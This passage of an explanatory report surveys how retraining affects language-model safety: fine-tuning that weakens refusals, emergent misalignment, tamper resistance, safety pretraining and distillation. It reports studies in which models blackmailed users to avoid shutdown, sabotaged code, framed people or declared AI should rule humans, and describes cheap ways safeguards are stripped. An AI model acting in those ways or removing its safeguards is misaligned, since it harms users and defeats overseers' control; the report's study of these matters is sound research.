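Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new hacking ability in place. The version trained on everything gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released version gained 47.7, or 83% as much. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) describes the change as a reduction in the model's offensive capabilities, which is true only in comparison with the version Moonshot didn't release. Compared with K3, which people could already download, the released version's hacking ability more than doubled.

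This is less surprising if hacking is mostly ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, try something and learn from the error message. Fixing bugs takes the same abilities, which Moonshot was trying to improve. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the test Nous used, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Removing material should work better for knowledge that has few other uses, such as the details of a particular attack.

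K3.1 Pro is also only a partial test of the approach. Moonshot built it by giving K3 much more training, so it started with anything K3 had already learned about hacking. A cleaner experiment would remove the material before pretraining began, but that would be far more expensive for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

If a developer leaves material out of training, an outsider can't restore the missing skill just by removing a refusal and has to supply the training themselves. For K3.1 Pro, this protection applies to at most the 9.5-point difference between the two versions, and an outsider with a good collection of cyberattack examples might recover some of that.

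## What happens to safety behaviour when a model is retrained?

Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit what the model can do. Most safety training instead leaves a model's abilities in place and teaches it not to use some of them. Later training can change that behaviour, just as it can change the model's answers about Tiananmen.

Safety behaviour here means refusing harmful requests, such as one for a script to defraud lonely people, and not doing harm as an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself with tools such as email or a code editor. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in tests, and recalls earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In the blackmail scenarios nobody asks for anything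 harmful, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still fail.

Tests of refusal usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Tests of agents usually report a misalignment rate, the share of scenarios in which the model takes the harmful action. A lower rate means safer behaviour on both measures.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

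Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train on their own data through OpenAI's servers. They then tested the models with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful.

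Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of a model obeying openly harmful requests cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. More surprisingly, training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a model into a tutor for high school students. The company means no harm and trusts the original safety training, so it may never check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

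Researchers have suggested two explanations for why retraining can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The model may forget its safety training, as it can forget other things. Or training that rewards only helpful answers may work directly against the safety training, because a refusal is unhelpful.

Other researchers have since found the same loss with different data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B after training on school mathematics, film review sentiment, and code. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 fulfilled 75.4% of harmful requests after training on just 100 examples from Alpaca.

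The same study made two other versions of Llama 3 that fulfilled no harmful requests before retraining. After retraining on the 100 examples, the version with little safety training (256 examples, judging by its name) fulfilled 85.7% of them, and the version with much more (10,000) fulfilled 59.6%. Extra safety training reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. Ji and colleagues found the opposite in their work on elasticity, where the models with the most safety training ended up least safe. But they then trained their models on unsafe answers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

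The effect on safety also depends on which harmless-looking examples a developer picks. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it moves a model's activations along a "compliance direction", which is similar in principle to the refusal direction that researchers use to edit models. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples badly weakened safety, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones generally left models safer than before fine-tuning.

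### What ordinary retraining does in practice

If the effect depends on the data and the method, we need to know which ones people actually use. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) counted the methods used by people who upload models to Hugging Face, and chose which to test based on those counts. They fine-tuned four models on ordinary conversations to make 235 versions, then tested each version on 11 kinds of hazard.

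All the methods tested train only a small number of values. LoRA and the related method IA3 adjust calculations inside the model. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the model unchanged and learn a string of artificial tokens to put in front of the user's prompt. LoRA and IA3 tended to preserve or improve safety, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning more often reduced it. The effect also depended on the starting model. Llama 3's safety changed little, Qwen 2.5 became slightly safer, Gemma's safety fell the most and Mistral's varied the most.

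Of the nearly 50,000 adapters that Taraghi and colleagues catalogued, about 96% use LoRA and only about 2% use either of the two riskier methods. The 75.4% figure therefore probably overstates the risk of a typical adapter on Hugging Face.

That figure also came from Llama 3, which Taraghi's team found comparatively stable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used full fine-tuning and a different dataset, and either difference could explain the disagreement. However, Taraghi's team notes that Qi's team found some methods that use less compute more disruptive than full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't safe in every case.

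Both studies fine-tuned their own models, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, removed more than half with a keyword filter, had a language model grade the documentation of the rest, and picked a varied set by hand. Their main comparison covers 14 models, including the two originals, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B.

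Change in score relative to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in points, from Han and Takahashi (higher is better, so a minus sign means a loss):

| Model | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (the base model) | −17.5 | −34.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
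| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated (refusals deliberately removed) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points, but that includes the base model, which never had the safety training, and a model whose maker set out to remove refusals. The other six models lost an average of 3.3 points. Most of that loss comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, and the remaining five lost 1.1 points on average. General ability fell by about 10 points across these six models, so ordinary retraining seems to have damaged skills more than safety, the reverse of what *When Safety Routing Breaks* found. However, the scores use different scales, and models this small may lose skills easily.

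The "abliterated" model's safety score barely changed, even though its maker tried to remove its refusals. Either the edit hardly worked, or the score doesn't depend much on the refusals it removed. In the second case, the small losses elsewhere in the table would be less reassuring.

The four Qwen derivatives did not become less safe on average. Their main problem was refusing harmless requests more often. Han and Takahashi selected well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so we can't use their results to estimate what share of all derivatives are less safe than their parents.

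### Safety in an answer's first words

Refusals can be easy to lose, possibly because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among several proposed mechanisms and credits it to later work by Qi and colleagues.

Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once an answer has begun "I can't help with", the natural continuation is a refusal. Once it has begun "Here are the steps", the natural continuation is a list of steps, and safety training may have done little to change that. A hypothetical model shows how much can depend on the opening. Suppose it gives a harmful request a helpful opening 1% of the time, and after such an opening it completes the harmful answer 90% of the time:

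0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% harmful answers

Now someone fine-tunes it on harmless examples, all of which start answering immediately. If this raises the chance of a helpful opening to 40% and changes nothing else, the result is

0.40 × 0.90 = 36% harmful answers

The model has learned nothing new about causing harm. It has only got used to starting with an answer.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, an account similar to Frank's division of censorship into detecting a subject and choosing a policy. The paper's main evidence is that refusals fell much further than the skills the researchers tested, as we'd expect if the damage were confined to a small part of the model's behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since many kinds of damage could produce the same pattern.

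The opening words also can't be the whole explanation. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attack that gets past defences that protect only the first tokens of an answer. A developer who trained a model to open every risky answer with a refusal would still have to stop it from going on to help.

### Narrow training that spreads

Losing refusals makes a model more willing to do what people ask. In emergent misalignment, the model behaves badly even without being asked. CrowdStrike suggested this as a cause of DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

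Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained no politics or philosophy. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as how to write insecure code.

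This is a different failure from the one Qi and colleagues found. Betley and colleagues found that their model still refused far more harmful requests than a model trained to fulfil them. A model that volunteers terrible advice could therefore pass a test that counts only refusals.

The effect isn't limited to code or to large commercial models. In follow-up work in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in small open-weight models, some with only half a billion parameters, using subjects such as bad medical advice. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. As with the political preferences in Liu and colleagues' experiments, recent training that has reversed a model's behaviour may itself be easy to reverse.

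Retraining a model on political answers is also narrow training, and its effects could conceivably extend beyond politics, making the model either more candid in general or less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

### Does removing political refusals remove safety refusals?

A Chinese model may refuse both a question about Tiananmen and a request for help with fraud. If it used the same internal mechanism for both, a company that removed the political refusals might also remove the safety refusals.

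Frank looked for such an overlap by comparing the political direction in five models with a "safety direction", the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions a and b:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Fully removing one direction also removes a share of the other equal to the cosine squared, which is 0.25% at a cosine of 0.05 and about 86% at 0.93.

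Cosine between the political and safety directions, from Frank:

| Depth in the model | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| Layers 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Layers 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

In the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft, the two directions are nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of around 0.05. The same is true of Yi, which hardly ever refuses political questions. In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, the two directions almost coincide in the early layers and separate in later ones.

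The GLM result is fragile. It fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero, when Frank used a broader set of political prompts. An earlier estimate for Yi similarly fell from 0.83 with only eight pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120 pairs. We therefore shouldn't conclude that Zhipu built its political refusals out of its safety training.

The low cosines are more consistent, but they are weak evidence that the model handles politics and safety separately. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine near zero, so we'd expect a low cosine even without any special design. Both directions also mostly describe what a prompt is about. A model could detect politics and crime in quite different ways and still use the same mechanism to refuse both. Frank argues that suppressing the political direction left safety behaviour intact,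 but those experiments scored answers to political prompts rather than to harmful requests.

Retraining is also a much broader intervention than suppressing one direction. It usually uses thousands of examples in which the model answers instead of refusing, and similar harmless examples have weakened refusals elsewhere.

### Two retrainings of DeepSeek-R1

The best available comparison is between Perplexity's R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, because both companies started from the same weights and wanted the model to answer political questions. Microsoft also included examples of safe behaviour, which made up roughly a quarter of its training set. These examples came from three collections in Tulu 3, a public training set, and cover harmful requests, attempts to trick a model and other requests it shouldn't fulfil (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, 2025).

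Microsoft tested all three models on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. A separate classifier checked both the visible reasoning and the final answer for harmful content. Checking both is sensible because a reasoning model could give harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 reduced harmful content by at least half compared with both the original R1 and R1 1776.

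A company can remove political refusals and strengthen safety refusals in the same training run. MAI-DS-R1 became safer while answering nearly all of the previously blocked political prompts, so it can't have improved simply by refusing everything. The safety examples are the most likely reason for the improvement, but Microsoft didn't publish a version trained only on the political examples, which would have shown how much the safety examples contributed.

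It's harder to say whether Perplexity's retraining made R1 less safe. Microsoft states in its model card that MAI-DS-R1 beat both R1 and R1 1776, but its written results don't rank those two against each other. The sample answers suggest the two behaved much alike. When asked how to steal certain cars, both gave an overview of the cars' weaknesses with a warning, while MAI-DS-R1 declined to give instructions. R1 may have had few safety refusals for Perplexity's training to remove.

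Some of Microsoft's improvement concerns copyright, one of the three main categories in its test. Another sample request is for the lyrics of "Piano Man". R1 and R1 1776 both tried to reproduce the song, and MAI-DS-R1 refused. A single attack success rate combines copyright requests with requests about chemical weapons, so readers can't tell from it which of the two improved.

Retraining may also have weakened refusals in Arete-27B. Nous Research trained it only on political subjects, using full fine-tuning and plain SFT, the kind of training that weakened refusals in the studies of Llama. Its political test and the two agent benchmarks that Razzaq reports don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests. An easy way to check for a change would be to run HarmBench on both Arete and the original Qwen3.8-27B.

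### Retraining that makes a model safer

Microsoft improved refusals by showing the model examples of refusing. Changing how a model acts in situations its training never covered is harder. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this problem at Anthropic, using older Claude models. Claude's weights aren't public, so Anthropic, its developer, did the retraining.

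The tests put the model in charge of a fictional task and gave it a chance to pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios (30 million tokens), in all of which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new answers to the same kinds of scenario, this time with the assistant also reasoning about its values. After training on these answers, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on answers that included the reasons for an action evidently generalised better than training on answers that showed only the action.

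Training on data so similar to the test can hide a problem without solving it. It improved scores on these scenarios but not on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on this kind of data, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues got their best result from examples that looked unlike the test. In these, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant, rather than acting itself, gives careful advice in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples produced a rate of about 1%, the same as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the audit too. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer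 to fit the principles better, the rate was 19%.

A narrow set of good examples improved behaviour well beyond its subject, which is close to the reverse of emergent misalignment. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

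The main tests cover only three kinds of misconduct, the company tested its own models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

Outsiders have tried the same idea on an open-weight model. In July 2026, the non-profit group LASR Callum listed three LoRA versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, trained on different mixtures of advice about dilemmas and general examples from Tulu 3. The total amount of training text stayed at about 1.5 million tokens. LASR-Callum reports results on Anthropic's kind of scenario and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules in order to reach a target:

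| Misalignment rate on | Original model, no fine-tuning | 10% advice | 20% advice | 40% advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | 37.2% | 24.7% | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| Anthropic-style scenarios | 65.5% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 19.5% |

When advice made up 20% of the training text, the ODCV-Bench rate fell from 37.2% to 19.2%. The advice may have caused the drop, but fine-tuning on any well-behaved conversations might also have helped. The group trained a version on Tulu 3 examples alone to check this, but had not yet evaluated it when the results were posted.

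Raising the share of advice from 10% to 40% improved results by 9.3 points on ODCV-Bench and 19.2 points on the other test. All three fine-tuned versions had the same amount of training, so this difference must come from the mixture. The missing control matters most for the step from no fine-tuning to 10% advice, which accounts for more than half of the total improvement on both tests.

The control's result hasn't arrived yet, and the control won't be a perfect match for the versions in the table. The group trained it only on the assistant's side of each conversation, while those versions were trained on the full text. The advice examples also include written reasoning, unlike the Tulu 3 examples. A version trained on reasoning about a neutral subject would help show whether the ethics or the reasoning made the difference. ODCV-Bench has fewer than 100 scenarios, so a few changed outcomes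 would noticeably change each percentage.

Training the control took under two hours on a single processor, which would cost less than $4 at the hourly rate that Ettinger and colleagues assume. When a model's weights are open, people can remove its safeguards for a few dollars, but they can also add better ones.

Han and Takahashi propose a repair that needs no training. They calculate a safety direction once from the original instruction-tuned model, turn it into a small add-on and attach it to that model's derivatives. In the Llama group, the add-on raised safety by about 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points the derivatives had lost. It also raised safety in the Qwen group, but with a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests and a larger drop in general ability. The add-on helps a company that wants a safe derivative, but anyone who has the model can detach it.

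### Can a developer make safety last?

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models resist deliberate attempts to remove their safeguards. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one method. Early tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so larger models don't seem to be much better protected.

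Five of the 21 models had special training to resist tampering, but it mostly failed. One did somewhat better than the rest, but its defence had already cut its general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, so the defence isn't much use to a developer who wants people to use the model.

Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. Post-trained versions of Qwen3 were usually a little less harmful after tampering than their base versions. Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, apparently because its post-trained versions wrote better answers to harmful requests, not because they refused fewer. The score reflects both whether a model complies and how good its answer is, so a less capable model can appear safer even if it refuses no more often.

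If safeguards added at the end of training come off easily, a developer could try adding them at the beginning, by changing the text that the base model learns from. This is called safety pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that was trained this way. Its makers had moderately unsafe web pages rewritten as safe text with more context. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into educational articles about the harm involved.

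The researchers gave SafeLM and a conventional model of the same size identical safety post-training, and both became reasonably safe. They then fine-tuned both on school mathematics. The conventional model became much more willing to fulfil harmful requests, while SafeLM kept most of its safety. Since the two had the same post-training, the difference must come from their pretraining. The elasticity theory would predict this result, because a model that drifts back towards its pretraining should stay safe if that pretraining was safe.

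SafeLM was considerably worse at general tasks, however, and few developers will retrain a large model from scratch to get this protection. Shang and colleagues therefore tried to pass it on by distillation. The conventional model, as the student, writes its own answers to prompts about safety. At each token, SafeLM works out which continuations it would have favoured, and training moves the student's probabilities towards SafeLM's:

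loss = Σₜ KL(student's probabilities at token t, SafeLM's probabilities at token t)

Because the student generates the answers, SafeLM corrects the student's own mistakes. Training the student on answers generated by SafeLM didn't work as well, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that models keep more of their other abilities when they learn from their own outputs.

After the same post-training and later fine-tuning, the student's attack success rate rose by 5.00 points on average, compared with 11.58 for a model that had only the usual safety post-training. The student also scored 48.20% on general tasks, while SafeLM scored 27.42%. The method also worked on larger Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a small safe model can be used to train a larger one.

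A rise of 5 points is still a loss of safety, and the later fine-tuning in this comparison was on harmless mathematics. *TamperBench* tests a much harder case, in which someone tries to remove the safeguards, but its 21 models didn't include SafeLM or its students.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effects of early safety training can last. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles before teaching them to chat, and the improvement survived a later round of reinforcement learning. But that later round also rewarded harmless behaviour. Shang's experiment is the better test of whether early safety training survives someone else's retraining, because its mathematics training did nothing to encourage refusal.

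## Do models carry a fixed national or corporate identity?

Shang and colleagues moved SafeLM's safety behaviour into a model that had not been trained on SafeLM's pretraining text. Political behaviour can move between models in much the same way, so calling a model Chinese or American is ambiguous. The label could refer to who made the weights, what the model calls itself, how it tends to answer, or how a law or contract classifies it. These usually agree for a model that nobody has retrained, but they don't for Arete-27B. Alibaba made the original weights, an American company changed them, and the model now adopts Beijing's account about as rarely as Western models do.

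### Who made the weights

Retraining can add contributors to a model whose names may not appear in the product's name, but it can't change where the original weights came from.

Cursor, a code editor from the American company Anysphere, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer intercepted the editor's traffic and found within hours that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest.

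That figure measures compute, which is a poor guide to how much training changes a model's answers. Nous Research removed nearly all of Qwen's state-aligned answers with very little training, because every example was about a politically sensitive subject. Cursor trained its model for programming, and could have used three times as much compute as Moonshot without changing the model's answers about Taiwan.

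The legal software company Harvey stayed closer to its starting model. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a model made from Moonshot's Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. In each task, the model gets a short request from a law firm partner and a folder of documents, and has to produce the finished work. Harvey trained only a LoRA adapter and left K3's weights frozen. The trained model met every requirement on almost twice as many unseen tasks as K3, a gain of 9 percentage points.

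Moonshot also influenced Tenet indirectly, because Harvey used another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to grade Tenet's work during training. Any bias in Kimi 2.6's grading could have shaped Tenet, even though Tenet did not learn by imitating Kimi 2.6's writing. This probably matters little for contract drafting, because Kimi 2.6 grades each task against a list of about 50 pass-or-fail points.

Harvey's published tests all concern legal work, so they don't show whether Tenet would describe Hong Kong's security law differently from K3. Hirundo's tests of decision models suggest that retraining for an unrelated purpose can leave a Chinese model's political behaviour in place, and Tenet is worth testing in the same way.

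### What a model calls itself

A model can't look up its own origin, so it generates its name like any other answer, based on examples from post-training or the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation. A company can usually change the name with a small set of examples or a single line of instructions, so the name is the least durable kind of identity.

A model that hasn't been taught its name gives whatever name its training text makes likely. People have posted enormous numbers of ChatGPT conversations online since late 2022, so an assistant may naturally write "I am ChatGPT". When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT.

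Researchers disagree about what models' mistakes about their own identity reveal. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, a 2024 paper by Li, Zhuang and colleagues, checked 27 models and found that about a quarter misidentified themselves. It compared the models' outputs, found no sign that one company had reused another's model, and attributed the confusion to hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, from 2025, treats the same kind of mistake as a symptom of distillation. It used adversarial prompts to make models contradict their official identity, and found signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models, but not in Claude, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao.

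A model may say it is ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or because its training data included web pages where other people had posted them. Comparing outputs could miss a small distilled dataset, while an adversarial prompt might push a model into claiming almost any name. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation. A correct name is even weaker evidence against it, because a developer deliberately training on Claude's answers can easily delete the word "Claude" from the file. In Cursor's case, the evidence was a label in the software's network traffic rather than anything the model said about itself.

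A model's name may still affect its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that their model behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If a developer's safety training ties good conduct to a particular name, a company that renames the model could unintentionally weaken the training's effect.

### How traits spread through distillation

How a model answers depends on the language and setting in which people use it, as well as on its weights. Post-training can also change its answers, and moved six of the seven model families that Bladon and Bent tested towards their maker's side. Distillation can pass a model's way of answering on to other companies' models.

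Liu and colleagues tested whether this can happen when the training examples contain no opinion questions. As teachers, they used pairs of the Llama 3.1 8B models they had trained on survey answers, such as one that favoured Democratic answers and one that favoured Republican ones. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (exam questions) or GSM8K (mathematics). The researchers then trained small base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on those answers and gave the trained models the political survey.

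The result is a difference between two students:

preference gap = agreement score of the Democratic teacher's student − agreement score of the Republican teacher's student

A positive gap between the two students shows that the choice of teacher made a difference, but it doesn't show that either student has become partisan. If the students agree with the Democrats on 56% and 48% of partisan answers, the gap is 0.08. The gap would be the same at 45% and 37%, where both students would favour the Republicans.

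The average gap was positive for all three question sets and all three student models, including on survey questions that the teachers' training hadn't covered. It was largest when the teacher was trained with SFT and then GRPO, and smallest with SFT and then DPO. Of the three students, Alibaba's model had the smallest gap. A preference that researchers had put into a Meta model could thus reach an Alibaba model through answers to mathematics problems.

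The students may have picked up a habit of choosing certain option numbers rather than a political opinion, since that habit was largely what the teachers had learned. WinoGrande also has numbered options, so a student could have copied the habit directly, and MMLU's lettered options might pass it on too. Some MMLU subjects, such as moral disputes and American foreign policy, also touch on values. GSM8K is the most convincing case because its answers are written solutions with no options.

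The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models.

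The paper includes a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its love of owls, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d. Let J be a table showing how strongly each output responds to each weight. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J × d. One small step of training towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by

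s = η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

d · s = η × |J × d|²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore can't point away from the change that produced the owl preference, even if every prompt is about numbers. If the student started from other weights, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only one small step, while real training takes many.

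Liu and colleagues did find transfer between families. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that traits can spread in two ways. A habit that shows in the wording, format or choice of answers can pass to any student that learns to imitate those answers. A preference that readers can't recognise in the teacher's output seems to pass only to a student with nearly the same starting weights. Liu and colleagues used real answers to real questions, which leave much more room for visible habits than filtered lists of numbers do. Nobody has yet shown which features of the mathematics solutions carried the preference.

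Arete's teacher, Inkling, doesn't share a base with Qwen, so a hidden preference in Inkling is unlikely to have reached Arete. Inkling's visible opinions could have reached it, because Arete learned by imitating tens of thousands of Inkling's answers about politics.

### A chain of teachers

Nous Research decided against Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American chip company Nvidia, partly because it suspected that the model had picked up bias from Chinese models. The suspicion is plausible, since TokenFeed's *Nvidia's new model was trained by its competition* reports that much of the synthetic training data for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano Omni came from Qwen, Kimi and OpenAI models. But in Nous Research's test, Nemotron 3 Ultra gave only two or three more state-aligned answers than Inkling. Inkling's higher fact score was a much better reason to prefer it.

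Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, but its first round of SFT used synthetic data from open-weight models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. That round used a small fraction of the computing, and reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts at tasks used most of the rest. The company also trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that censors might restrict.

Kimi K2.5 therefore helped to train Inkling, and Inkling trained Arete, whose weights came from Alibaba. American companies say that Moonshot, which developed K2.5, has collected answers from American models on a large scale. If some of those answers were used to train K2.5, the chain runs from American models to a Chinese one, then to an American one, and then to a Chinese model that an American company was trying to make more Western.

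| Model and developer | Starting weights | Other model used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Arete-27B (Nous Research, US) | Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba | Inkling, as teacher |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, US) | None | Kimi K2.5 and others, as early teachers |
| Tenet (Harvey, US) | Kimi K3, from Moonshot | Kimi 2.6, as judge |
| Llama trained on R1's answers (DeepSeek, China) | Llama, from Meta | DeepSeek-R1, as teacher |

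Two models with the same teacher don't necessarily behave alike. CrowdStrike found that the Llama version in the last row wrote insecure code in response to much the same political phrases as R1 did. Inkling, by contrast, gives almost no state-aligned answers. It also scores 78.0% on the harmful requests in FORTRESS, a test that asks for help with weapons and violence, compared with 54.1% for Kimi K2.5. After its early training on data from Kimi, Inkling went through a great deal of other training, some of it specifically against censorship, which could have removed any behaviour it had learned from Kimi. It may also never have learned much of that behaviour, because a developer can leave political questions out of the data it takes from a teacher.

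### Did Moonshot distil Kimi K3 from Claude?

Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced Claude model. In the same post on X, Kratsios said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia processors in Thailand. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the distillation "a heist".

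Many researchers objected that the officials had given no evidence, that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and that distillation is common in the industry (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must therefore have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

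Xian's point rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and no company could pretrain a model that large in two weeks. The timeline doesn't rule out a short round of SFT on Fable's answers at the end. Inkling shows that a developer can use another model's answers for a small part of post-training while doing most of the work itself. Xian's argument depends on Moonshot having had no access to Fable before 1 July, and it doesn't apply to the older American models that the accusation also covered.

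The evidence about earlier conduct is more specific. According to a letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), American AI companies said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with American models. In one case, a Chinese developer switched half of this traffic to a new American model within a day of its release. A company can see such patterns in its own records, so these claims are easier to believe than a post without any evidence. But it can't tell from those records how many of its models' answers Moonshot used to train K2.5 or K3, or how much difference they made.

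Some of the dispute is about the word "theft". Opening fraudulent accounts can break a company's terms of service even if copyright doesn't protect the model's answers. Nous avoided this problem by choosing an open-weight teacher. A rule against distilling closed models would therefore allow Inkling's distillation from Kimi but prohibit Kimi's alleged distillation from Claude, although the training method could be identical.

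Even if the accusation is true, K3 isn't simply a copy of Claude, because a developer who distils a model decides which questions to ask it. Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers about programming and none about Taiwan, and then K3 would have some of Claude's coding habits along with Moonshot's political training. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted in the House letter, similarly warns that a distiller can leave out the original model's safeguards.

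### Do rules about Chinese models cover retrained ones?

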